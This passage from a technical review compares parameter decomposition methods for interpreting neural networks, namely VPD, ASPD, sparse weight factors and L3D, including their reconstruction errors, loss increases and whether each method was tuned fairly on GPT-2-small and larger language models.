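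They also added random ablation tests to the transcoder. Interpretability fell to 0.18 on GPT-2-small and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, a larger drop than the weight-sum term caused on either model. The researchers still think such tests could be valuable because they encourage subcomponents that people can edit independently, but say adapting them to ASPD would take considerable work.

### Whether VPD had a fair chance

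VPD's poor scores are less informative because Cao and colleagues did not tune it for these models. They used the learning rates from the original four-layer model and the same minimality-penalty coefficient for all three networks. Bushnaq and colleagues say these settings need the most adjustment for each new model. Cao and colleagues also used 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2-small matrix, eight times as many as VPD originally used for a matrix of the same shape. The recommended number is within about a factor of two of what the matrix needs, although extra capacity did little harm on the four-layer model.

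The strength of Cao and colleagues' weight-sum penalty is hard to judge because their formula sums the squared errors, but their code may average them. The original VPD run used a coefficient of 10 million on an average over 28.3 million weights, so each squared error was multiplied by about 0.35. Cao and colleagues used a coefficient of 1,000. Their penalty on each weight was therefore about 2,800 times as strong as the original if their code sums the errors, or about 1/800 as strong for the GPT-2-small matrix if it averages them.

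Counting a subcomponent as active only if its causal importance exceeded 0.1 raised VPD's interpretability on GPT-2-small from 0.37 to 0.53, almost level with the transcoder. With the same threshold, it reached only 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.26 on Qwen-3-8B. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't help either. These checks make it unlikely that VPD failed on the larger models just because of how the researchers counted active subcomponents, but they don't replace a search over the learning rates and the minimality coefficient.

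The experiment may also have put VPD at a disadvantage because VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, and removing parts of one matrix in the middle of a deep network may change that output very little. A method that learns from the matrix's own output gets a much clearer signal. Adding such a signal improved VPD's interpretability slightly on all three models, but left it far behind ASPD.

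### Sparse factors that approximate the weights

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) approximates a network's weights without requiring an exact match. It replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A pairs with a row of B to form a rank-one subcomponent that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. Because A and B have a limited number of nonzero entries, AB generally can't equal W.

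The method has two versions, and both minimize error from D = W − AB, the part of the weights that the factors miss. The standard version minimizes the average squared length of the output error that D causes on sample text. The version without sample text minimizes the sum of the squared entries of D, the same kind of error that SPD's faithfulness loss measures.

For example, suppose only one of two weights can be kept. The first is 1 and multiplies activations of about 0.1, and the second is 0.5 and multiplies activations of about 10. Dropping the second gives a squared weight error of 0.25 but a squared output error of about 25. Dropping the first gives a squared weight error of 1 but a squared output error of about 0.01.

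When components can't sum exactly to a network's weights, a closer fit to the weights can preserve the network's behavior less well. Yan and colleagues found this in an MLP matrix, W, of GPT-2-small. They compared factors fitted to W with factors fitted to its outputs, in both cases using a quarter as many nonzero entries as W. The factors fitted to W had a reconstruction error of 36.6 percent of W's Frobenius norm, compared with 41.5 percent for those fitted to the outputs, but the latter raised the model's loss less. This is one of the cleanest tests available because both versions use the same matrix, factorization and budget of nonzero entries.

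At moderate sparsity, the loss rises very little when the factors replace this one matrix:

| Replacement | Tokens used | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, half as many nonzero entries as W | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Sparse factors, a quarter as many | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
| Transcoder with 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| VPD trained on the matrix's own output | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

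These figures are less comparable than they appear. The sparse factors run with every subcomponent on, whereas the transcoder and VPD use only those selected for each token. VPD would also be almost exact with everything on. Yan and colleagues select subcomponents later, when they look for a circuit for a particular task and replace the other subcomponents' activations with their averages. They then score the circuit against the factorized model rather than the original, so the score doesn't include the error from the factorization.

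When the factors replaced all 48 of GPT-2-small's attention and MLP matrices (the model stores queries, keys and values in one matrix per layer), the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. The researchers then trained the nonzero entries further, keeping the zeros in place, and the loss fell to 3.44. They trained only for next-token prediction, with no term for staying close to GPT-2-small's weights or outputs. The lower loss shows that the new model predicts text better, but not that it works more like the original. Newly learned weights have replaced part of what the factors failed to capture, and a circuit found in those weights may not exist in GPT-2-small.

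Yan and colleagues also tried two factorizations that reproduce a matrix exactly, one based on singular value decomposition and one on random perpendicular directions. Both needed more connections than the sparse factors to preserve the model's performance on a task, so an exact sum isn't enough to produce small circuits. But counting connections favors sparse factors by design. A subcomponent of the exact versions has 3,840 connections, while a sparse factor averages 1,536 at the moderate setting, so the exact versions would have to use 60 percent fewer subcomponents to match the sparse factors' connection count. The two kinds of factorization also differ in both exactness and sparsity, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of either.

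The comparison with VPD has a similar problem. The original form of VPD, trained on the model's final output, never came close enough to the other methods' loss, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so the researchers used the version trained on the matrix's own output. Their stated objective for this version on GPT-2-small includes an output error and a minimality penalty but no random or adversarial ablation. Their overview of the methods also mentions parameter reconstruction, so it is unclear whether the weight-sum penalty remained. Their result is a reason to prefer local training, which ASPD also used, when replacing a single matrix, but it provides little evidence about the constraint or the ablation tests that distinguish VPD.

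### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in parameter space without constraining their sum. Their method, L3D, compares the model's output on one input with a reference output, which the model produces on another, randomly chosen input. It calculates the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would reduce or increase that difference.

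L3D learns a set of low-rank directions such that a few of them can reconstruct each gradient. If G is the gradient and Ĝ is the reconstruction from the selected directions, training minimizes

‖G − Ĝ‖ / ‖G‖

The directions all have length 1 and arbitrary signs, so adding them up would not produce anything meaningful, let alone the original weights.

L3D's directions also describe something different from APD's components. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₂ is 0. That weight contributes nothing to the output, so a component of the weights has nothing to capture there. But changing w₂ would change the output whenever x₂ isn't zero, so the gradient can point along w₂ and L3D can find a direction there. L3D identifies weight directions that the output is sensitive to, which the network may not currently use.

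| Network | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | 19% |
| Ten inputs, with outputs that mix them | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs | 32% |
| Attention block of a small language model trained on stories | 40% |
| Convolutional block of a vision model | 23% |

On the toy model with five features, L3D found directions nearly parallel to the correct ones despite the 19 percent error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. The 32 percent error is simpler to explain, because they let L3D select a tenth of its directions on average, which is half a direction per input when there are only five.

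Chrisman and colleagues found many of the directions in the language model interpretable, including some for common phrases and for names in a dialogue. The vision model had a smaller reconstruction error, but its directions seemed harder to interpret, so this error is a poor guide to how much a person can understand. They suggest analyzing the error to characterize the "dark matter" of parameter decomposition, meaning the parts that a method like theirs fails to capture.

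In the toy models, moving the weights along one of L3D's directions mostly changed the outputs that depended on that direction, even in the network that computes squares. In the model with five features in two dimensions, moving the weights far enough switched a computation off. Switching one off is harder in more complicated networks, because the gradient describes only small changes and L3D doesn't measure how far the existing weights already go along a direction.

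### Where the unexplained part ends up

Dropping the constraint changes where each method records what it fails to explain:

| Method | Do the components have to sum to the weights? | Where the unexplained part is |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Yes, if Δ counts as a component | Subcomponents marked unneeded, and Δ |
| Transcoders | No | An error in each layer's activations |
| ASPD | No | An error in each matrix's output |
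| Sparse factors | No, they approximate the weights | The discarded difference W − AB |
| Sparse factors after further training | No | Altered weights, mixed with newly learned ones |
| L3D | No | An error in each gradient |

After training, one could still make the subcomponents of ASPD or the sparse factors sum exactly to the original matrix, by subtracting them from it and keeping the difference as one more component. For the sparse factors, this would be reasonable for a single matrix, since the model performs almost as well without the difference. If all 48 matrices were replaced, the differences would contain weights that the model needs. For ASPD, the difference might be as large as the matrix itself, as in the example with four input directions, and would mainly cancel subcomponents that are never supposed to be active together. This wouldn't work for L3D, because its directions have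 no fixed size to subtract.
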